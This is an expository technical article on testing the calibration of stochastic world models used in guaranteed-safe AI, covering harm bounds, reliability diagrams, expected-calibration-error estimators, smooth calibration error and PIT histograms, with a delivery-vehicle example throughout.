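# Checking the calibration and predictive adequacy of stochastic world models

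## Why must a world model's probabilities be checked against reality?

A world model is a description of an environment that lets someone predict where an action would lead before taking it. A stochastic world model gives these predictions as probabilities. If s is the present situation (the state), a is the action and s′ is the state one step later, the model is a conditional distribution, P(s′ | s, a), which spreads a total probability of one over all possible next states.

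An autonomous delivery vehicle's state, for example, might include its position and speed, how wet the road is, and where nearby people and cars are. Its actions are steering, accelerating and braking. For each combination of state and action, the model gives a probability that the vehicle will make an emergency stop, slip or collide with something within the next second. The vehicle chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. To predict a whole delivery round, an engineer starts from one state, lets the policy choose an action, draws the next state from the model, and repeats from that state. The resulting simulated trajectory is called a rollout. A hundred thousand rollouts give an estimate of how often the vehicle would collide on that round if the model were right.

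A slip probability of 1% can reflect chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). On wet cobbles, a tyre may grip one time and slip the next for reasons that no sensor on the vehicle detects, which is chance. If the builders have almost no records from cobbled streets, the 1% is close to a guess, which is ignorance. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that most systems also never see the true state. These systems act on a history of observations, from which the model builds an internal state, and that state may omit a pedestrian behind a parked van.

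Checking a world model against reality requires held-out data, meaning records of states, actions and outcomes that the builders did not use to fit the model. A flexible model can reproduce its training records almost perfectly and still predict new ones poorly.

### Proofs about a model

The comparison matters most when someone proves a theorem about the model and offers it as evidence about the world. Guaranteed-safe AI works this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a family of approaches with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable; formally, it assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number and supplies a guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on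 the probability of failure. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, the specification is a rulebook, and the world model covers road users, weather and time of day and is partly learned from data. For the delivery vehicle, the specification could be "no collision during the round", and the verifier would then give a harm bound, an upper limit on the probability that the policy violates the specification.

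Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because they think that testing an AI system directly cannot give enough assurance. They note that testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. A proof covers cases that no tester thought of, but it covers them only within the world model, as the framework's definition makes explicit. The empirical question therefore moves from the AI system to the model. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), gives an example that applies to the delivery vehicle. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast and will still score well in any test that uses the same model. A verifier that works from that model would make the same mistake.

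The framework partly answers this by including uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system capable enough to be a serious danger must itself be able to plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models ought to be possible. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. These replies have some force, but even if a good model is possible, we still need evidence that a given model is good and a way to establish ε. One possible approach comes from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which proposes that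 agents learn models that support formal analysis and cites work in which the error of the learned abstraction is measurable.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if built. The levels depend on testing to different degrees. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and because nobody can read its workings, comparing its predictions with outcomes provides nearly all the available evidence. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which can also be checked by whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written down. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. An expert may well notice that a model omits black ice, but it is much harder to tell by reading whether a slip probability should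 be 0.001 or 0.003. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, but the initial conditions must still be inferred from data. For a vehicle, these would include tyre wear and oil on the road. Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. This leaves nothing to calibrate, but few useful claims about a van in traffic would meet that standard. One system can mix levels, with strong models of its own hardware and weaker ones of the people around it, and its harm bound then depends most on the weaker models.

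A model can also be formally valid and still describe the wrong situation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write formal models of nine games, three attempts each, and compared the results with their own reference models. Of the 135 programs, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked, among other things, that the programs ran and the probabilities were consistent. Only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean structural agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sensible models may split the same game into different states, so 28 probably understates how many were usable. Still, 106 programs passed the audit without matching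 the reference exactly.

### From harm in the model to harm on the road

How much does an error in the model cost the harm bound? The usual way to measure the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|$$

Here B ranges over all events, and "sup" can be read as "the largest value of". Suppose that for the next second on a wet street the model assigns probability 0.970 to nothing happening, 0.020 to a slip and 0.010 to an emergency stop, while the true probabilities are 0.960, 0.030 and 0.010. The two distributions differ by 0.01 on "slip" and by no more than that on any other event, so the distance is 0.01.

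The same definition works for whole trajectories. Let P be the true distribution of the vehicle's trajectories over a delivery round under its policy, and Q the distribution that the model gives under the same policy. Let H be the set of all trajectories that violate the specification, here those with a collision anywhere in them. Then

$$P(H)=Q(H)+\big[P(H)-Q(H)\big]\le Q(H)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The equality only adds and subtracts Q(H). The inequality holds because H is one of the events B, so the gap on H cannot exceed the largest gap on any event. So the real probability of harm is at most the model's probability of harm plus the total variation distance between real and modelled trajectories.

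Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a collision in the model is at most 1 in 1,000,000, and the distance between the model's trajectories and the real ones is 1 in 1,000. The sum is 0.001001, so the proof supports a bound of only about 1 in 1,000 on the street. Improving the proof a thousandfold, to 1 in a billion, would change the sum only in the sixth decimal place, while halving the model error would roughly halve it. To support a bound near 1 in 1,000,000 on the street, the distance would also have to be around 1 in 1,000,000, and confirming a distance that small takes a very large amount of data. The distance can also grow with the length of the round, and once it gets near 1, the inequality still holds but no longer gives a useful bound.

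Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, apply this inequality to a drone. They train a policy on a simplified model in which the policy sets the drone's tilt directly, and allow it a small failure probability δ. They then prove that in the fuller model, where a separate controller must produce the tilt, the policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ minus an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two models' trajectories. In simulation, with δ at 0.025, they tested a range of controllers from 100 starting conditions each. Safety violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also tracked the requested tilt worst.

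That agrees with the theory, but the setting was favorable. Rabiei and colleagues could bound the distance because they had equations for both the model and "reality", which was a second, more detailed simulation. Nobody has equations for a real street, so the distance between a world model and the world has to be inferred from data or assumed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses data. It fits probability intervals to recorded trajectories, and its main theorem combines the statistical confidence that the resulting model soundly covers the real system with the safety probability that a verifier proves on the model. The theorem is for the in-distribution case, where the environment is the one that produced the recordings.

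### A worst case over events

Total variation distance is a demanding measure because it depends on the event whose probability the model gets most wrong, even if that event has nothing to do with harm. Suppose the delivery vehicle's model stamps every predicted state with an even number of milliseconds, while the real logs always carry odd ones. The event "the time stamp is odd" then has probability 0 in the model and 1 in reality, so the distance is 1, its maximum. The inequality then permits any amount of harm, although the model's collision probabilities may be exactly right. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have a total variation distance of one and still give the exact value, or expected total reward, of every policy. The same corollary shows that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the model's ranking of two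 actions. This is a problem for a planner choosing between two nearly equal routes. It matters less for a harm bound on one fixed policy, because a small total variation distance over the whole trajectory loosens the bound only by that small amount.

The derivation above needed only the gap on H. A test of the harm event can therefore be less demanding than a test of the whole distribution, because it compares one predicted probability with one observed frequency and ignores details such as cloud shapes and the colours of passing cars. However, collisions are rare, so few records bear on them directly. Slips and emergency stops are more common, and many collisions begin with one, which is one reason to have the model predict them as well. The test result also holds only for that specification and that policy, whereas a small total variation distance over trajectories would cover every specification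 for the same policy.

### Calibration, sharpness and adequacy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the events to which it gives 10% happen. Suppose one delivery round in ten includes an emergency stop. A model that gives 10% for every round is calibrated. So is a model that gives 1% for the two thirds of rounds that are quiet and 28% for the third that pass a school at closing time, if those are the actual frequencies. The second model is sharper, meaning that its predictive distributions are more concentrated. Sharpness does not depend on outcomes, so a model that always gives 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible even if it is always wrong. Calibration on the harm event, in the situations that the harm bound covers, is close to what the inequality requires. Sharpness matters because a verifier using the first model could never certify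 the quiet rounds, however safe they are.

Predictive adequacy means being accurate enough in the respects that matter for the model's intended use. The 10% model is adequate for scheduling deliveries but not for deciding how fast to pass the school. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish sufficiency for a task from sufficiency for safety, since two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* favors basing the duty to validate on a model's intended use rather than its type. That seems right, and it makes a general certificate for a world model hard to imagine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment.

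Tests can refute a stochastic world model but never prove it right. Suppose a model gives a slip probability of 1 in 1,000 for each hard stop on a wet road, and the held-out data contain 10,000 such stops. The model predicts about 10 slips. If there were 40, the chance of seeing at least that many under the model would be less than one in a billion, assuming the stops are independent (one icy afternoon could break that assumption), and the engineers should discard the figure. If there were 11, the model would pass, but so would models that predict 0.9 or 1.3 slips per 1,000 stops, and so would any model that agrees with it on the recorded streets but is badly wrong about a steep lane the vehicle has never entered. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this last point. They construct worlds that produce identical records over any number of episodes but differ in what untried actions would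 have done. No amount of passively collected data can therefore settle whether a bad result came from the agent's decision rule or from its world model.

A pass is weak evidence on small data, and a failure on very large data can reflect an error too small to matter. With ten million wet stops, a true rate of 1.05 per 1,000 would be enough to reject the model's 1.00, a difference that would matter in few uses. For a harm bound, a limit on the size of the error is more useful than a pass or a failure. Eleven slips in 10,000 stops imply, with 95% confidence and again assuming independence, a true rate below about 1.8 per 1,000, which an engineer can use in a safety calculation.

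## How do reliability diagrams and calibration error work?

If a model gives the same slip probability for every wet stop, an engineer can test it by counting slips. But a world model usually gives a different probability in each situation, and few situations recur enough times to measure a frequency for each one. A reliability diagram therefore pools situations to which the model gave similar probabilities.

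A reliability diagram checks the probabilities a model gives to a yes-or-no event, such as the delivery vehicle braking within the next ten seconds. For each held-out record, the engineer notes the probability the model gives the event and whether the vehicle braked. The engineer then sorts the records into bins by stated probability and, for each bin, plots the average stated probability on the horizontal axis against the share of records with braking on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the engineer can treat one outcome at a time as the event, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) does for classifiers with many classes.

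The table below does this for 1,000 records. To keep the arithmetic short, the model states only five different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Times the vehicle braked | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
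| 0.9 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The points fall below the diagonal on the left of the diagram and above it on the right. This model is underconfident, which means its probabilities are too close to the middle. An overconfident model has the opposite pattern.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With B bins and n forecasts in total, let bin k hold n_k forecasts with average stated probability p̄_k and observed frequency ȳ_k. Then

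$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{B}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar y_k-\bar p_k\big|$$

For the table, this is the sum of the last column, 0.020 + 0.010 + 0 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.05. On average, the stated probability differs from the observed frequency by five percentage points.

The formula estimates the average gap between each stated probability and the true frequency of the event among all situations that receive exactly that probability. Nobody observes this average directly. The literature calls both the average and its estimate ECE, so here "exact ECE" means the true average and "binned ECE" means the estimate.

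Exact ECE can be used to bound how often a harmful event occurs. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that exact ECE is the total variation distance between two distributions. One pairs each stated probability with the real outcome, and the other pairs it with an outcome drawn at random with that probability. The real frequency of the event is therefore at most the average stated probability plus the ECE. In the table, the average stated probability is 0.37, so an exact ECE of 0.05 would cap the frequency at 0.42, and the actual frequency is 0.36. The cap applies only to that event and to situations like those in the records, and a margin of 0.05 is too large to be useful for an event as rare as a collision.

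### Noise, cancellation and the number of bins

Binned ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the true probability of braking is 0.5 in each of 67 situations, the observed frequency will rarely be exactly 0.5. Its standard deviation is about 0.06, and the expected absolute gap is about 0.05. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps do not cancel across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model whose 1,000 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, in 15 bins of equal count, the expected score is about 0.04. The expected score grows with the square root of the number of bins divided by the number of forecasts, so 100 bins would give about 0.10, and 10,000 forecasts in 15 bins would give about 0.012. An ECE of 0.04 is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the number of bins.

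Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, generated artificial data from those curves so that they knew the true calibration error, and compared it with the estimates. The upward bias was worst when the model was perfectly calibrated, which is the case a developer is trying to confirm. At a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a miscalibration of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 forecasts, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10 points.

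Using fewer, wider bins reduces the noise but lets errors cancel. Suppose a model forecasts 0.05 for half the situations in a bin and 0.15 for the other half, and the true frequencies are reversed. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.10, so the bin's gap is zero, although every forecast in it is wrong by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. For any choice of bins, they also construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 (using the root-mean-square version of calibration error). Their experiments suggest that milder cancellation is common. For an image classifier whose confidences they had corrected with a fitted curve, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice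 that.

Binned ECE can therefore come out too high or too low. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the two effects together. They assume that the true frequency changes at most L times as fast as the stated probability. For bins of equal width, the expected distance between the estimate and the exact ECE is then at most

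$$\frac{1+L}{B}+\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

The first term comes from cancellation and shrinks as B grows, while the second comes from noise and grows with B. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to n^(1/3), and both terms then shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3). Equal-count bins give the same rate. This rate is slow, since halving the error takes eight times as much data. The constants in the bound are loose, so it is more useful for deciding how the number of bins should grow than for computing error bars.

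Equal-count bins usually work better in practice than equal-width bins. Many classifiers assign high confidence to nearly all their predictions, so equal-width bins put almost every forecast in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. A world model that assigns tiny probabilities to most events would have the same problem in the lowest bin. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins had lower bias for every binned estimator tested.

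Debiasing removes the part of the score that comes from noise. It is simplest for the squared version of ECE, which averages squared gaps. In a bin with observed frequency ȳ and m forecasts, chance alone adds about ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1) to the squared gap, so the estimator subtracts that amount. In the table, the average squared gap is 0.00325 (square root 0.057). Subtracting the average noise term of 0.00070 leaves 0.00255 (square root 0.050). Meteorologists developed this estimator, and Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of forecasts it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the plain estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. Debiasing does not fix cancellation inside a bin, but the lower noise makes narrower bins practical.

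Other methods choose the number of bins from the data. Roelofs and colleagues increase the number for as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. Their method had less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic miscalibrated models and more on perfectly calibrated ones. Kängsepp and colleagues show that computing binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data, where the curve runs parallel to the diagonal inside each bin and jumps between bins. Cross-validation can therefore be used to choose the number of bins, by fitting the curve with various numbers on one part of the data and keeping the number that best predicts the rest.

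### Why exact ECE jumps

Exact ECE is flawed even with unlimited data, because a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly. Suppose that half of a vehicle's hard stops are on a polished surface where it always slips, and half are on a rough surface where it never does. A model that cannot distinguish the surfaces forecasts a slip probability of 0.5 for every stop. Half the stops end in a slip, so the model is calibrated and its ECE is 0. Now suppose the model changes slightly, so that it forecasts 0.501 on the polished surface and 0.499 on the rough one. Every stop with a forecast of 0.501 ends in a slip, and no stop with a forecast of 0.499 does. The ECE is now 0.499, although no forecast moved by more than 0.001 and the new forecasts are, if anything, more informative.

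The example comes from Gopalan and Hu, who also point out that whether binning hides the jump depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.499.

One repair is to measure how far the forecasts are from being calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines this distance as the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the slip example it is at most 0.001, because moving both forecasts back to 0.5 would calibrate them. The distance depends on which situations the model could treat differently, which a list of forecasts and outcomes doesn't show. The paper therefore uses a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values compatible with the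 forecasts and outcomes.

Smooth calibration error is a quantity that data can estimate and that stays close to the lower distance. To compute it, give each stated probability p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, multiply the weight by the outcome (1 or 0) minus p, and average over all forecasts. With free choice of weights, the largest possible average is exact ECE: the best weights are +1 wherever the model's probabilities are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. Smooth calibration error is the largest average when the weights must change gradually, by no more than the forecasts themselves change:

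$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(p)\,(y-p)\big],\qquad |w(p)-w(p')|\le |p-p'|$$

In the slip example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. The error for the five-bin table is 0.021, with weights that rise steadily from −1 at 0.1 to −0.2 at 0.9. Gopalan and Hu prove that moving the forecasts by δ on average changes the smooth calibration error by at most 2δ.

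*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) collects the guarantees for the smooth calibration error. The lower distance is always between half and twice the smooth calibration error. The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one, which is a much weaker guarantee, since a lower distance of 0.01 still allows an upper distance of 0.4. It is mathematically impossible to estimate the true distance from forecasts and outcomes alone much more closely than this kind of square-root relation allows.

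Whether a small smooth calibration error is good enough depends on how the forecasts are used. A weight of 1 everywhere counts as gradual, so the smooth calibration error also caps the difference between the average forecast and the overall frequency of the event. That is enough for an engineer who only averages the model's probabilities, but not for a policy that acts on a threshold. If the two forecasts in the slip example are swapped, the model forecasts 0.499 where the vehicle always slips and 0.501 where it never does. The smooth calibration error is still about 0.0005, but a vehicle that slows down only when the slip probability exceeds 0.5 will make the wrong choice at every stop. Exact ECE does detect the problem, with a value of 0.501. Gopalan and Hu give the corresponding guarantee: for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, someone who takes the forecasts at face value loses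 at most twice the exact ECE, on average, compared with the best possible use of the same forecasts. Smooth calibration error allows only weaker guarantees of this kind, and only if the decision maker first adds a little random noise to the forecasts, which blurs the threshold.

### Estimating without bins

Kernel estimators replace bins with a moving average of the outcomes of neighboring forecasts, giving nearer neighbors more weight. The width of the neighborhood has the same role as bin width, and a poor choice distorts the estimate just as much. The kernel estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tested had by far the largest bias on realistic models, although it did best on perfectly calibrated ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a newer method, SmoothECE, that sets the width automatically. It smooths the differences between outcomes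 and forecasts and searches for the width that equals the resulting error, so worse-calibrated models get wider neighborhoods.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid choosing a bin number or width by using only pairs of neighboring records. They sort the records by stated probability, subtract the forecast from the outcome in each record, multiply each difference by the one next to it, and average the products. Neighbors have nearly the same forecast but independent random variation in their outcomes, so the variation averages out and the squared calibration error remains. In expectation, the result never exceeds the squared version of exact ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the sum of all the rises and falls in the model's error as the stated probability goes from 0 to 1.

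The term V cannot be dropped. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that no estimator of exact ECE works for every possible world, however large the sample. Suppose that all the forecasts are close to 0.5 but no two are identical. In one world the outcomes are fair coin flips, and the model is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, the ninth decimal place of each forecast determines the outcome, in a pattern so irregular that the outcomes look like coin flips. The squared calibration error is then close to 0.25, but no one could distinguish the two worlds using a sample of realistic size, and an estimate halfway between the two values would be off by about 0.125 in both. Nobody expects roads to behave like the second world, so it is reasonable to assume some smoothness, but a safety case that cites an ECE relies on that assumption.

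*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates ECE by guessing whether each forecast is too low or too high. On four fifths of the records, it fits a curve that corrects the model's probabilities, then uses that curve to make the guess for each remaining record. If the guess is "too low", the record contributes the outcome minus the forecast, and if it is "too high", the forecast minus the outcome. The estimate is the average contribution after each fifth has been held out in turn. If every guess is right, this equals the exact ECE in expectation. A wrong guess subtracts an amount that should have been added, so on average the estimate can be too low but never too high.

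One test compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on yes-or-no events, using 176 real classifiers and artificial outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fitted their curve and measured the error on the same records overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for V-ECE and its variants. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true ECE. For ordinary ECE, 15 plain equal-count bins were about as accurate overall as V-ECE. Many of the classifiers were already nearly calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the test covers badly calibrated models less well.

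Because V-ECE tends to be too low, it is better suited to showing that a model is miscalibrated than to showing that it is well calibrated. If V-ECE is clearly above zero on enough data, the model is miscalibrated. A harm bound needs an upper limit on the error. The simplest way to get one is to restrict the model to a fixed set of probabilities, as in the table. Each bin then contains identical forecasts, so errors at different forecasts cannot cancel within a bin, and ordinary confidence intervals limit each gap. Kumar and colleagues recommend a method of this kind, which corrects the probabilities with a fitted curve and then replaces each one with the average for its bin. The drawback is that the model can no longer distinguish between situations in the same bin.

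### Telling noise from error

A consistency band shows where each point of the diagram would usually fall if the model were perfectly calibrated. For a bin with m forecasts at probability p, the 95% range is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/m). The ranges for the five-bin table are:

| Stated probability | Range if calibrated | Observed frequency | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.05 | no |
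| 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.25 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.80 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.95 | yes |

The gap of 0.05 at a stated probability of 0.1 is strong evidence of error because the bin holds 400 forecasts. Gaps of the same size at 0.3 and 0.9 could be chance. Older diagrams often had far too little data for such judgments. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which it rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would often miss by that much in 15 forecasts, so this result is little evidence that the forecasts were too low.

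With five bins, a calibrated model has a 23% chance of at least one point falling outside its own 95% range, so a single stray point is weak evidence of miscalibration. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes along with more recent tests, combines the bins. It squares each bin's gap, divides by p(1 − p)/m, and adds up the results. For the table, the sum is 23.4. For held-out forecasts from a calibrated model, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom and would reach 23.4 about three times in 10,000.

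Resampling provides the same kind of test for any calibration measure. It keeps the 1,000 forecasts, draws an artificial outcome for each one from its stated probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. The artificial scores show the ECE to expect when the model is right. For the table they average about 0.022 and reach 0.05 roughly once in a thousand runs, so the measured 0.05 is mostly real miscalibration rather than sampling noise. Both tests treat the records as independent. Records taken a second apart on the same street are nearly identical, so a test that counts them separately will find errors that are not there.

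Chatterjee and Barber provide a test without bins that is valid at any sample size and needs no smoothness assumption, but it has low sensitivity. With 1,000 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, their statistic has to exceed about 0.025 to reject calibration, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.16. They also give a version for large samples.

The bins can also come from the data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, sort the forecasts and merge neighbors wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises. Two engineers with the same data then get the same diagram, whereas their diagrams could differ if each chose the number of bins. The method assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The diagrams can include either consistency bands or confidence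 bands. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the departure from the diagonal. A confidence band surrounds the observed curve and gives the range of true frequencies compatible with the data.

For a harm bound, the confidence band is the more useful of the two. At a stated probability of 0.5, the observed frequency matches, but with 150 forecasts the true frequency could be from about 0.42 to 0.58, so the data show only that the error is probably below 0.08. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) builds a test on this idea, in which the data must establish that the forecasts are calibrated. A small sample makes an ordinary test easier to pass but makes this one harder, which is appropriate for a safety claim.

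### The forecaster who always states the base rate

The vehicle braked in 360 of the 1,000 records. A forecaster who stated this base rate, 0.36, every time would have an exact ECE of 0, compared with the model's 0.05. These forecasts would be calibrated but not sharp, like those of the model that gives every delivery round a 10% chance of an emergency stop. They would be useless to a planner because they would be the same for the 400 situations in which the vehicle braked 5% of the time and the 100 in which it braked 95% of the time.

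A developer can unintentionally move towards this forecaster. Merging the model's probabilities into fewer values makes calibration easier to achieve and verify, and merging them all into one value produces the base rate. Any team that selects models by ECE alone will prefer the constant forecast to the model in the table. The team also needs a measure of how well a model tells situations apart. Proper scoring rules combine this with calibration in a single number.

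## How is a full predictive distribution tested?

A reliability diagram tests the predicted probability of a yes-or-no event, but harm often depends on a quantity. When the delivery vehicle brakes hard, its model predicts a probability distribution over the stopping distance. A verifier may need the probability that the vehicle takes more than 12 metres to stop on one street and more than 15 metres on another. An engineer could draw a separate reliability diagram for each distance, but the probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole distribution using one number per stop.

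Let F(x) be the model's probability that the vehicle stops within x metres. If the vehicle actually stops after y metres, the PIT is z = F(y), the probability the model gave to stopping within that distance. The model's distributions for the four stops below are normal.

| Surface | Predicted mean (m) | Predicted standard deviation (m) | Actual distance (m) | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.79 |
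| Wet asphalt | 11.0 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| Wet cobbles | 14.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 0.93 |
| Gravel | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 0.12 |

If the forecast is right, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that y really has the distribution F, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for any u between 0 and 1,

$$P(z\le u)=P\big(F(y)\le u\big)=P\big(y\le F^{-1}(u)\big)$$
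$$=F\big(F^{-1}(u)\big)=u$$

The result does not depend on the shape of F, so an engineer can pool stops on cobbles with stops on asphalt even though the model predicted a different distribution for each.

The transform dates back at least to the 1930s. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) proposed using it to judge forecasts, as part of what he called the prequential approach. This approach uses only the sequence of forecasts and outcomes, so it suits a black-box simulator.

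### Reading the histogram

The engineer sorts the PITs into bins of equal width and draws a histogram. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) finds 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 1,000 independent stops and 10 bins, a correct model should put about 100 stops in each bin, and 95% of the time a given bin will hold between 81 and 119. The table gives the expected counts for three wrong models. One has a standard deviation 0.75 times the true one, another has one 1.25 times the true one, and the last has the correct standard deviation but predicts distances half a standard deviation too short.

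| PIT | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 168 | 96 | 83 | 78 | 75 | 75 | 78 | 83 | 96 | 168 |
| Too wide | 55 | 92 | 110 | 120 | 124 | 124 | 120 | 110 | 92 | 55 |
| Too short | 37 | 52 | 63 | 73 | 83 | 94 | 107 | 124 | 149 | 217 |

A model that is too narrow produces a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land at the edges of its distributions. A model that is too wide produces a hump, and a biased one produces a slope. The same counts also give the coverage of prediction intervals. The eight middle bins make up the central 80% interval, and for the narrow model they hold only 66% of the stops.

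The right-hand bin matters most for the vehicle. If the vehicle always leaves a gap equal to the model's 90th percentile, it should overrun that gap in 100 of 1,000 stops, but with the biased model it overruns in 217. The bin also combines all distances beyond that percentile, so the histogram is of little use for checking the model's predictions of distances that occur once in 10,000 stops. Versions of the PIT restricted to the tail can test those predictions.

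A U-shaped histogram can also have another cause. If the model predicts distances that are too short by half a standard deviation on half the streets and too long by the same amount on the rest, about 127 stops land in each end bin, even though the predicted spread is correct on every street. Widening the distributions would flatten the histogram without correcting the predicted distances.

### Samples and counts

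Many world models produce samples instead of a formula for F. The engineer can run such a model nine times from the same starting state, pool the nine simulated distances with the real one, and record the rank of the real one. If the simulated distances are 9.2, 9.6, 9.9, 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 11.0, 11.5 and 12.3 metres and the real one is 11.2, its rank is 8 out of 10. If the model is right, the real distance is like another draw from the model, so each rank has a probability of one tenth. A histogram of ranks over many stops is read the same way as a PIT histogram. Three groups of meteorologists independently introduced this rank histogram in 1996 and 1997 to check ensemble forecasts, which run a weather model many times from slightly different starting states.

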